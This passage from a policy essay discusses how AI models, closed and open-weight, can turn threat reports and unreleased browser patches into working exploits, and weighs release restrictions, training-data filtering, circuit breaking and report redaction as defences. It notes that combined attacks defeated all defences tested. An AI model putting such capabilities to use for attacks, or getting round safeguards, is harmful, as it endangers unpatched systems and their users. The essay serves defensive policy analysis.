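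Restricting Claude Mythos 5 kept its level of ability at attacking networks from the public for about five months. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about as well as each other at attacking three simulated networks. Anthropic had expected the gap to last slightly longer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes its forecast from June that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

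A five-month delay is long enough to repair many flaws, and defenders whom Anthropic had turned away could also use Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the delay protects only against attacks that need the best model. Choi and colleagues' system used a 2025 model to turn long Korean incident reports into working attacks. Open-weight models have now caught up with closed models from June 2026, so restricting the newest closed model probably does little to stop attackers from reconstructing attacks this way.

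Sometimes neither kind of restriction helps. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the code but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser at about $1,000 each, which a group as rich as Conti could easily afford. An attacker using this method doesn't need a threat report, and because the model is open-weight, there is no account for a provider to ban.

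Safeguards on commercial models are still worth having. Google found in May 2026 that many attackers use ordinary commercial services. Running one of the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware or a willing hosting company. Some less skilled attackers will give up after a few refusals. In the earlier formula, safeguards can reduce N, the number of attackers who try, even when they can't stop the determined ones.

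### Leaving dangerous texts out of training

A developer could release an open-weight model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software removed documents containing two or more terms from a list about dangerous biology. In some versions, another AI model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

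The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a biology test and showed no clear loss in other subjects. They also largely resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words). That was more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, which is where an attacker would put a threat report. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It made the models worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined two kinds of attack.

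O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if people could find the same text with a search engine. This holds for an exam question whose answer is in the text, but it is less reassuring for malware, because few of the people who can read the public Earth Alux report could write the backdoor it describes.

Filtering would also be harder in computer security. A backdoor sends messages, reads files and starts other programs, as much ordinary software does. A model that had learned none of this would program poorly, and one trained without threat reports might write worse detection rules.

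Filtering could, however, make redaction more effective. When an author leaves out a step, a model trained on hundreds of similar reports may be able to guess it. A filtered model might not, unless the step is ordinary programming. Researchers could test this by giving redacted reports to a filtered and an unfiltered model and comparing how often each fills in the missing steps.

### What an author can leave to the model's safeguards

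| Detail in the report | Protection from safeguards on closed models | Sensible choice for the author |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's passwords or internal addresses | None, because people can use them without a model | Leave them out permanently |
| Finished exploit code | None, because it already works | Delay it, unless attackers already have it |
| Steps that an open-weight model can turn into code | Little | Keep the steps that defenders need and cut the rest |
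| A description that only the best closed models can turn into an attack | Some, for a few months | Publish it if most users will have the fix by then |

How much a few months help depends on how quickly people install the fix. Suppose that only a restricted model can exploit a description today, that open-weight models will be able to in five months, and that half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix each month. By the time open-weight models catch up, about 3% of the machines will still be vulnerable. If the flaw is in a hospital device that nobody can update, every device will still be vulnerable. An author could publish the description in the first case but should be much more careful in the second.

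McArdle's advice to test a report before publication also needs a change. If a commercial chatbot refuses to build anything from a draft, the author learns very little about whether the draft would help an attacker, because the refusal comes from the chatbot's filter. A fairer test would use a strong open-weight model on an isolated machine, or a closed model through vetted access.

Vetted access can also reduce the harm that redaction does to defenders. If a report leaves out a proof of concept, a defender approved by OpenAI can ask a model to write one, while an attacker using the public version gets a refusal. The report's author can then withhold more, and approved defenders can still test their fixes. This works only while attackers lack an open-weight model that can write the proof of concept, and it doesn't help small companies that never applied for access.
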